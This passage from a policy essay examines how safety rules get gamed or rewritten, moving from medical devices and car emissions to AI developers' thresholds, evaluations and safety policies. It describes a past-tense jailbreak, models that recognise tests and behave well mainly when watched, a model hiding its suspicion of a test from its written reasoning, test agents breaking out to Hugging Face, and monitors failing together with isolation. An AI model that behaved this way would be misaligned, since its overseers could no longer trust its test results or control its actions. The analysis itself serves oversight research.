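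These studies show that the lighter route lets dangerous devices through, but none measures whether strict approval pushed devices onto that route. To show that it did, a researcher would have to find a date when the FDA made full approval harder, and check whether companies then redesigned or relabelled their products to qualify for 510(k).

### AI updates that seem too small to test

A company that modifies a device it has cleared through 510(k) makes the initial decision about whether the change could significantly affect safety and so needs a new application. AI developers have the same discretion over model updates, usually with no regulator to review the decision. OpenAI's exemption for most fine-tuned and compressed models is one example.

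In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report in which it normally describes a new model's safety tests. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Critics objected that it was better at programming than its predecessors, and that outsiders could not check the company's judgement without the report. OpenAI may well have been right about the risk, since it already had more capable models on the market. But a developer can exempt a model from public safety reporting if it gets to decide what counts as a frontier model.

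A few days later, an update to GPT-4o showed that the size of a change is a poor guide to what it might break. The new version flattered users and endorsed some plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy. A full set of dangerous-capability tests would not have caught the problem either, because those tests check for help with weapons and hacking.

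Google had a similar dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card (its version of a system card) several weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a commitment on safety reporting, which Google denied. The argument was over whether an experimental release counted as a release, although people outside the company could already use the model.

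In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity but had not applied all the safeguards against misalignment that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the requirement was meant for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The developer decides whether its own check applies both when the meaning of a rule is in dispute, as it was here, and when the question is the size of an update.

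Small updates can also add up. Suppose a developer repeats its full tests only when a model is at least 25% more capable than the previous version, on some agreed scale. Five updates of 10% each would make the model 61% more capable (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) without triggering the tests. If the developer instead compared each update with the last fully tested version, the third update would trigger them, since 1.1³ ≈ 1.33. Version 2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, dealt with this by requiring a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

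Another solution is to agree in advance which changes are small enough not to need a new review. The FDA lets manufacturers of AI-based medical devices submit a plan that describes future updates and how they will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those updates without a new application. General-purpose AI models change in less predictable ways, so a similar plan for them would probably have to rely more on a standard set of tests that the developer runs on every update.

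Researchers can only infer whether stricter testing makes developers split their work into smaller updates. They could compare the sizes of updates before and after a developer tightened its rules. An unusually large number of updates just below the size that triggers full testing would be good evidence, but only if someone other than the developer measured the sizes.

### Uber's move to Arizona

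In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with an employee at the wheel to take over when necessary. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, but Uber refused to apply, arguing that its cars were not autonomous because they needed constant supervision. A week later the state cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor had publicly welcomed the company.

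On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported the following year that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at her phone, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that it wouldn't interfere with Uber's own system.

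The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its operators, who had worked in pairs until the company switched to one per car. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as another contributing factor.

Uber's move from California to Arizona helps to explain why it did so much testing in Tempe, but California's permit would probably not have prevented a crash like the one that killed Herzberg. The state required trained operators, insurance and reports on collisions and on how often people had to take over from the software. It did not test whether a car could recognise someone crossing the road away from a crossing. Uber also got a Californian permit in March 2017, a year before the crash, so the dispute was no longer keeping it out of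 the state when Herzberg died.

Public reports might have helped indirectly. If Arizona had required Uber to publish how often its operators took over, outsiders might have noticed that its cars were doing badly and asked questions. This is speculative, and it concerns Arizona's lack of reporting more than the strictness of California's rule.

Uber publicly moved its cars from California to Arizona, but nobody measured how much risk moved with them. A single death is not enough to establish a rate. To estimate how much risk moved, a researcher would need to know how many miles Uber drove in each state, how dangerous each mile was, and how much testing the company would have done in Arizona if California had not enforced its rule.

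### AI companies and national borders

A permit requirement for testing cars applies where the cars are, so Uber could avoid California's by taking its cars out of the state. The EU's AI Act instead applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they built them. A company can't avoid the Act by moving its laboratory abroad, but it can by staying out of the European market.

In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed several AI features there the same year. Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection and Apple's about competition law, so these cases show that regulation can affect where companies release AI products, but not that a safety threshold has done so.

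A delay in Europe protects Europeans from some harms more than others. While it lasts, it prevents European users from getting bad medical advice from the model, but it does much less to protect a European hospital from a cyberattack, because the attacker can use the model from another country. If the developer releases the model everywhere else, the European check has little effect on the most severe risks, though it doesn't make them worse. It would displace risk only if something else changed, such as the developer putting less work into safety because it no longer had to satisfy European regulators.

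Strict rules could also help less careful developers. If one company refuses a customer's request, the customer can try another company or download a capable open-weight model. Those models would exist anyway, so only the extra use caused by the refusal counts as displacement. This displacement could be larger for a legitimate security researcher who needs help with an exploit today than for someone who was only curious. It may also grow if the extra customers give a less careful developer the money to build better models.

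Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks have really changed and announce the decision, and it promises to remain more protective than the other developer. The clause makes some sense, because a safeguard achieves less once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But it also means that one careless release could lead a second company to weaken its checks, and a third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify weakening its own.

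There is only weak evidence so far that safety rules move AI development between countries or companies. Companies have many other reasons to prefer one place to another, including electricity, chips, skilled staff and investors, and the main safety laws are too recent for a proper comparison. Researchers could start by studying whether customers switch models. If a company makes its model refuse more requests on a known date, and a less restrictive competitor soon receives more requests of the same kinds, some of the use has probably moved. Researchers would then have to find out how much of that use was harmful.

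## Passing or rewriting the test without lowering the risk

A company can comply with a stricter safety rule where it applies without reducing the risk. It can learn to pass the test without making its product safer, or it can change the rule if it wrote the rule itself. European carmakers did the first for more than a decade, and researchers have measured the result unusually well.

### CO₂ in the laboratory and on the road

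In 2009 the EU limited the average CO₂ emissions of each carmaker's new cars. The target for the whole industry was 130 grams per kilometre by 2015, and a maker that missed its own target had to pay a fine. Each car's official figure came from a laboratory test, in which the car ran on rollers through a gentle 20-minute cycle of accelerating and braking.

In a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. Cars sold in 2001 emitted about 8% more CO₂ on the road than in the laboratory, and cars sold in 2017 emitted about 39% more.

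Over the same period, the average official figure for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 118.5. Adding the gap gives a rough estimate of real emissions:

2001: 170 × 1.08 ≈ 184

2017: 118.5 × 1.39 ≈ 165

Official emissions fell by 30%, but real emissions fell by only about 10%, so about two thirds of the apparent improvement did not occur outside the laboratory. If the gap between the two had stayed at 8%, real emissions would have fallen to 128 grams.

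Some of the widening had innocent causes. An engine that switches off at red lights saves more fuel in a test full of stops than on a motorway, and the test ignored air conditioning. But makers also took advantage of loose rules, which let them overinflate the tyres, tape over gaps in the bodywork and start with a fully charged battery. All of this lowered the official figure without helping buyers.

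Mathias Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, used car sales from 1998 to 2011 to study how carmakers met the EU emissions standard. Reynaert found that official emissions fell by about 14% in response to the standard, mostly because carmakers gamed the test. They also added some fuel-saving technology, but raising the price of inefficient cars relative to efficient ones and selling smaller cars contributed very little.

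Several countries began taxing cars by their official CO₂ figure at about the same time, so the EU standard was probably not the only cause. But the taxes and the standard both rewarded a low laboratory figure, and the gap widened much faster after they were introduced. The evidence here is better than for most ways of getting round a safety rule, because researchers could measure both the test result and what it was supposed to represent.

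Gaming the test meant that the rule prevented less harm than it appeared to. This isn't displacement, because the emissions didn't move somewhere else, but it does mean that any displacement offsets a larger share of the real savings. If a researcher calculates a displacement ratio of 0.15 from official savings, and only a third of those savings are real, the true ratio is 0.45.

### What changed after 2017

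In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old laboratory cycle with a longer and faster one. It also introduced an on-road test, in which a car drives in ordinary traffic with measuring equipment on its exhaust. The on-road test sets limits for nitrogen oxides and fine particles but not for CO₂, so the two reforms had different effects.

The on-road test followed the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Other makers' diesels also exceeded European limits several times over in normal driving, often without such software. Software that detects a laboratory is of little use if the regulator also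 tests the car in traffic. Since the on-road test was introduced, roadside measurements have found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesels.

The new laboratory cycle at first narrowed the gap between official and real-world CO₂ emissions. ICCT found that the gap for German cars was about 8% in 2018 but had grown to about 14% by 2022. New cars now carry a meter that records their fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission published the first results from these meters, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted about 24% more CO₂ than their official figures, and diesel cars about 18% more.

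Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure. Transport & Environment, an environmental group, found a ratio of nearly five in later meter data for cars registered in 2023. The gap exists mainly because the official calculation greatly overestimated how much owners would drive on electricity. A car could therefore pass an honest laboratory test and still have an official emissions figure that was too low. The EU is now revising that assumption in stages, which it can do because it has data from real use.

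Carmakers also had a reason to overstate emissions on the new test. The EU planned to set its 2025 targets as a percentage cut from emissions measured under the new cycle, so a higher starting figure would make the later target easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission reported signs that some carmakers were declaring higher emissions than their cars produced, and lawmakers changed how the baseline was set.

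### Training for the test

AI developers can also improve a test result more than they improve the product. If the training data contains a test's questions, or many similar ones, the model may learn the answers without gaining the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Safety training can be too narrow in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote harmful requests that GPT-4o almost always refused, putting them in the past tense so that they asked how people used to make a weapon instead of how to make one. With 20 attempts at each request, their success rate rose from 1% to 88%. GPT-4o would have scored very well on a test that used only direct requests. This could happen even if OpenAI hadn't trained the model for that particular test, as long as the training examples and the test used similar wording.

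A developer may also submit a version of a model that customers never get. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in a ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. The public version later ranked far lower. The ranking measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe the model is, but a release evaluation would be just as misleading if the developer tested one version and released another.

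The remedy is to keep some tests secret and replace them often. But secret tests make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims, and new tests make it harder to compare a model with its predecessor.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also notice that it is being tested. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's safety policy since April 2026, calls this evaluation awareness. The framework treats it, together with a model's ability to change its behaviour during tests to satisfy the developer, as a possible route to losing control of an AI.

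An AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without being deliberately programmed to, as Volkswagen's software was. Tests often have unrealistic details, such as a company with no history or a confidential file left open. A model trained on a lot of text about AI testing can recognise these details, and training that rewards good behaviour in such situations may teach it to behave well mainly when they are present.

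To measure how well models recognize tests, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave them records of conversations and asked which came from tests. The best model did much better than chance but somewhat worse than people. Developers also count how often a model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model did this in roughly one in eight conversations in an automated safety audit.

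Models probably recognise tests more often than their outputs show. Interpretability researchers can look for signs of this in a model's internal activity. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity in Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's reasoning also referred more often to being tested, and further experiments showed that such reasoning itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

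The problem has worsened in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo examined an early version but gave no formal assessment, because the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo doubted the results would reveal much about its alignment. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test, but its written reasoning did not mention one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company can't guarantee that it will always be able to show its models won't commit serious sabotage, since they may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

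A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *r* be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use and *p* the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, and behaves as it would in real use in the others, then

measured rate = *r*(1 − *p*)

Suppose that the model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and recognises 75% of tests. It will misbehave in 0.5% of tests. If the developer then trains it to meet a stricter threshold, and the training only raises *p*, the share of tests it recognises, to 95%, the measured rate will fall fivefold to 0.1%, but the model will still misbehave in 2% of real tasks.

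The real effect is probably smaller, because a model may recognise a test without behaving differently, and a model that often mistakes real work for a test may also behave better at work. But developers can measure *p* only roughly, and they rarely know *r*. The best way to estimate *r* is to monitor real use, as the fuel meters do for cars. OpenAI took a step towards this by replaying situations from its long-running model's internal use, since models find it harder to distinguish tests built from real work from the work itself.

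### Counting changes to company thresholds

Unlike carmakers, who could influence the tests but could not rewrite the law, AI developers write most of their own thresholds. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold can therefore change the threshold and leave the model as it is.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often developers weaken their safety policies and whether they tell readers. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of 12 developers' policies, then compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies, one commitment at a time. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, how firmly it bound the company or what the company had to do as a result. Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post.

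Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. For eight of the 12 pairs, the company had published an account of the revision. Those accounts did not describe 64% of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to tell what had changed and in which direction. They omitted about half of these changes and mentioned the rest only vaguely.

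The 75% figure overstates the trend toward weaker commitments because it leaves out 173 entirely new ones. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings drops to 48%. A change that weakened a commitment in one way and strengthened it in another was also coded as a weakening. Neither figure is weighted by importance, so a promise to stop training a dangerous model counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting every six months.

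The coding is also open to question. AI models from Anthropic did the first pass, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Other models mostly agreed on which changes were material and whether they were weakenings, but agreed less on whether the company had announced them. Zhu also found that companies announced strengthenings more clearly than weakenings, but that difference almost disappears if vague mentions count as announcements.

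The counts vary greatly from one revision to another:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
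| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's policy of December 2025 strengthened more commitments than they weakened. The first two were substantial revisions, but xAI changed only four existing commitments, and weakened 24 in its next revision six months later.

Some companies weakened their thresholds by removing numbers that outsiders could have checked. Google DeepMind had based one threshold on whether AI was substantially speeding up AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the factor of two and the dates, in a revision that the company said had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI replaced a limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test with a general statement about acceptable risk. A vaguer threshold is easier to pass because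 the company has more freedom to decide what counts as passing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies weakened some commitments without a clear justification. It scored the companies' 12 policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. If a policy doesn't state this, the company can change how much risk it accepts without revising the policy.

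### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

Meta made the most striking change of wording in its April 2026 revision, and announced it openly. The response to a model with High risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the response to one with Critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta now promises to continue developing a Critical model only if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

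The change is smaller than the labels make it seem. The old policy also told staff to reduce a High-risk model to moderate risk, which implies that they could then release it. The new policy requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks before the company may release such a model.

Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. The old test was mainly whether a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in it. The new test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one, meaning be a material factor, which many more models could do. The policy now also covers loss of control, internal deployment and protection for whistleblowers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous".

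The new policy is more rigorous than the old one in identifying dangerous models but more permissive about releasing them. Whether the total risk goes up or down depends on the safeguards. Suppose the old policy caught 2 of 10 dangerous models and kept them off the market, while the new one catches 6 and releases them with safeguards that remove 80% of the harm. If each model would otherwise do 1 unit of harm, the old policy prevents 2 units and the new one prevents 4.8. If the safeguards remove only 30% of the harm, the new policy prevents 1.8 units, slightly less than the old one. The company that wants to release the model also judges how well the safeguards work.

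Zhu found an earlier change at Meta that got less attention. In March 2025, the company replaced its published policy file with an edited one under the same version number. The edit narrowed the policy from models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones to only those that exceed them. A company that stayed just behind the leaders could then have argued that its policy did not apply. The 2026 version closes most of that gap, since it also covers a model about as capable as one that Meta has already found dangerous.

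### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A year later, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk, using temporary measures if necessary. Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account of the revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

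Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. It had never been quite unconditional, though many people thought it was. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless rival seemed about to cause a catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes the same point in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he admits that it was easy to get the impression that the promise was binding.

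Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is that its thresholds were too vague to settle arguments about risk. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result doesn't persuade them.

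Anthropic also says that governments have moved slowly and now care more about competitiveness. It adds that one company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models, citing a report by the research organisation RAND. The report says that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

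Williams and Freund also describe an incentive for Anthropic not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because crossing it would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict threshold can therefore make a company's own risk assessments less honest. This argument rests on incentives, and Anthropic has not said that it ever misjudged a model for this reason.

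Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also promises that if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can contain the risk or loses the lead. Under the old policy, it promised stronger security for more capable models, but it now only recommends this for the whole industry.

In return, the company promises a public list of non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. These reports also cover models it uses only internally, if they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. That is an improvement, because a release test helped least in the stages before release. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would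 break. They still object that Anthropic mostly judges its own progress and could have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

Two of the thresholds also changed as models came closer to them. Version 2.2 had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to argue in writing that it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept a much higher one, for AI that would double the speed of AI progress.

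The other change concerns new kinds of biological weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the threshold in force in April, which covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams make such weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this already covered many existing models. It said the wording didn't match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise it. Under version 3.4, from July, a model crosses the threshold only if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. One part of the definition became stricter, however, because the damage now has to be only comparable to that of COVID-19 rather than far worse.

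Anthropic may well be right that the old wording was poor. But a company that wanted to avoid an inconvenient result would say the same, and outsiders can't tell from the new text which reason was behind the change. It would help if the company published its current models' results under both the old and new definitions whenever it changed a threshold.

### When restraint by one company helps less

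The main argument for the new policy is that one company's restraint may not lower the total risk. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would become less able to do safety research.

The displacement ratio makes part of this argument more precise. Suppose a company withholds a model. Let *s* be the share of its use that moves to rival models, and *k* the harm from each of those uses compared with the same use of the withheld model. Then

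D = *s* × *k*

If half of the use moves, the decision makes things worse only if the rivals' models are more than twice as harmful. If nearly all of it moves, they only need to be slightly more harmful. The formula leaves out the longer-term effects that worry Anthropic most, such as losing influence over the industry. It also leaves out some benefits of a pause. Other developers learn from the leading models and sometimes copy them, so a leader's pause could slow those developers too.

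Anthropic says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so there is no evidence yet of a pause that made the world less safe. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic put off pretraining new models, but only for a few weeks, which is too short to show what harm a long pause would do. The argument against pausing is stronger for a year-long pause than for a month-long one, and a policy could have retained a commitment to short pauses.

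The same concern lies behind an April 2025 clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's risky release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires that any such change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Zhu counts the clause as a weakening, but one that OpenAI's change log stated plainly.

The condition about overall risk is sensible but easy to satisfy, because a second model seems to add very little risk when a rival's model already gives criminals everything they need. However, if the rival later repaired or withdrew its model, this would achieve much less if criminals could switch to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 similarly lets the company consider its risk relative to competitors when it decides on a release. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk this way, their standards could decline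 together.

Anthropic's current policy also contains a clause that could strengthen its safeguards. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. OpenAI's clause instead allows it to lower its requirements, which start out stricter than Anthropic's promises. Neither company seems to have announced a change under its clause.

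### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two models from April 2026 show how much the choice of thresholds can matter, although the best-known comparison of them is partly misleading. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Both were very capable at hacking.

Anterola and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently because only OpenAI had a threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, which they say led to stronger safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, completing it in 6 of 10 attempts compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but this did not trigger any part of Anthropic's policy.

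They are right about the policy. Version 2.2 stated that hacking might eventually need a threshold and included a commitment to investigate. Version 3.0 omitted the subject, and version 3.4 still has no threshold for hacking.

Their account of what the companies did is less reliable. Anthropic, which had no cybersecurity threshold, released its model more cautiously than OpenAI did. It offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly because of the model's hacking ability, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT for paying customers. OpenAI had already treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in February and announced its trusted-access programme that month, so GPT-5.5 was not the first model to trigger those measures.

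The test results are uncertain too. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the simulated attack, reported in April that Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The figure of 6 may come from a later version or a later round of tests. Even a result of 6 against 2 is weak evidence that one model is more capable, because with so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

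The comparison shows that a written threshold helps outsiders predict what a developer will do. A customer or a regulator could predict OpenAI's response, at least roughly, from its published policy. They could not have predicted Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview, because it was a decision about one model and Anthropic's policy would have allowed a general release.

Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies strengthen their safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget. Both models would have crossed that threshold. A shared rule would make it harder for a company to rewrite an inconvenient threshold on its own. But if the rule relied on one well-known test, developers would have a reason to train their models to fail it, and a model that recognised the test might fail it deliberately. The rule would need several tests, some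 of them secret, and a way to check whether the models were performing as well as they could.

They also estimate how much extra cybercrime a model would cause under different kinds of release, and conclude that the harm is clearly acceptable only if the model is kept to internal use. They acknowledge that most of the numbers behind the estimate are their own assumptions. The estimate also covers only people who misuse a model to attack others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested inside OpenAI, and no criminal was directing them, so a threshold based on this estimate would count internal testing as the safest stage of development.

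## Checks at every stage and what they would cost

If a release check does nothing about the risks of training, testing and internal deployment, the obvious remedy is to add checks at those stages. A few laws have begun to do this, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and the head of Anthropic both proposed going much further. But every new check takes time and money, and gives companies a reason to do risky work where the check doesn't apply.

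### Internal use in the law

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, would require of a company that uses a powerful model itself without selling it. They are the EU's AI Act, with a code of practice that tells developers how to comply; California's Senate Bill 53, which is in force; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which was still only a bill, introduced in Congress in September 2025.

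| Rules | Does internal use count? | What the developer must provide | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use, unless its sole purpose is scientific research | A general safety framework, and reports of serious incidents at any stage | The detailed report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market |
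| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the use is extensive | Confidential quarterly summaries of the risk, and reports of incidents within 15 days | Nobody independent checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the use is extensive and in New York | The same summaries, and reports of incidents within 72 hours | No independent check, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| Proposed federal act | Not for enforcement, which starts at release | Code, data and weights, if a regulator requests them | Regulators must already know which company to investigate |

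Neither state law defines extensive use. A company might let only ten people use a model, but if those ten run thousands of agents on the company's code, the risk could be greater than if every employee used it to write emails.

Internal models also change faster than companies report on them. A public model usually stays the same for a while because customers build products on it, but staff can retrain an internal model and connect it to new systems every week. The state laws don't specify which changes require a new report before the next quarterly one. The EU code requires a new assessment after a "material" change, but lets the developer decide what is material.

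Customers, researchers and journalists find many of the faults in public models, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model, so regulators have little chance of noticing a problem themselves. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people.

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as the use of a working system and treat development separately, so a rule about internal use could leave another gap by missing the training and testing that come before it. OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. Incident reports would cover some of what happens in those earlier stages, but only after the harm has occurred.

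None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model or letting its staff use it. The EU's AI Office can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but that power applies to models on the market.

### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a law that would require permission for any model whose developer plans to use more than a set amount of computing to train it. The proposal adapts the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft.

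To apply for a Training Authorization before training begins, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow, and lets the regulator verify that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator writes a list of requirements for legal deployment, called the Certification Basis, and the developer plans experiments to test each one. For example, one requirement might be that outsiders can't get the model to plan a cyberattack, and the experiment might give hired attackers 500 hours to try. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues instructions for keeping it safe after deployment and a deployment card that states where and how the developer may deploy it.

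This design protects against theft much better than a release test, since the regulator checks security before there are any weights to steal. It also sets the tests before anyone has seen the results, which makes it harder for a company to rewrite a threshold that its model is about to cross. This second protection is incomplete because the regulator writes the requirements during training, when the developer already has some idea of how the model is doing.

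A developer whose model fails the final experiments still has the model and could use it internally. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the five main challenges for its scheme, and recommends better ways to track large amounts of computing and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The other challenges include writing a complete list of requirements, finding experiments that reliably test them, and keeping the process from slowing American innovation too much. The compute threshold may also fail to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

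*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 as evidence that approval works. That record is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and a collision over Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people. Flying is still extremely safe, but the FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, and an AI model would be several generations out of date after a wait that long.

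### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI's reviews before each new stage, and the safety cases it proposed in September 2026 for frontier training runs, don't depend on a regulator. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents won't cause serious harm outside the company. In a simple case, the smaller claims would be that the agents can't reach the internet, that a monitor will detect it if they do, and that staff will then stop them in time. Attempts to break out of the training environment would test the first claim. Staff could plant examples of bad behaviour to test the monitor, and hold drills to see how quickly they can stop a run.

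The leak of 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published its proposal, shows how such an argument can fail. Isolation failed. The monitor worked, but staff were slow to stop the agent. A drill might have revealed that delay beforehand.

Several layers of protection can also help less than they seem to, because the layers may fail together. Suppose each of the three layers fails in one dangerous attempt out of 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But a model capable of escaping isolation may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor fails in half of the cases where isolation has failed, and the third layer's failure rate stays the same, the combined rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or once in 200. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how often the layers fail together, as well as evidence about each layer.

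Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the organisations responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for so long was safe. An AI company that wants to continue an expensive training run could easily make the same mistake. At the least, someone who would be happy to see the safety argument fail should read it before the run continues.

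### Amodei's five proposals

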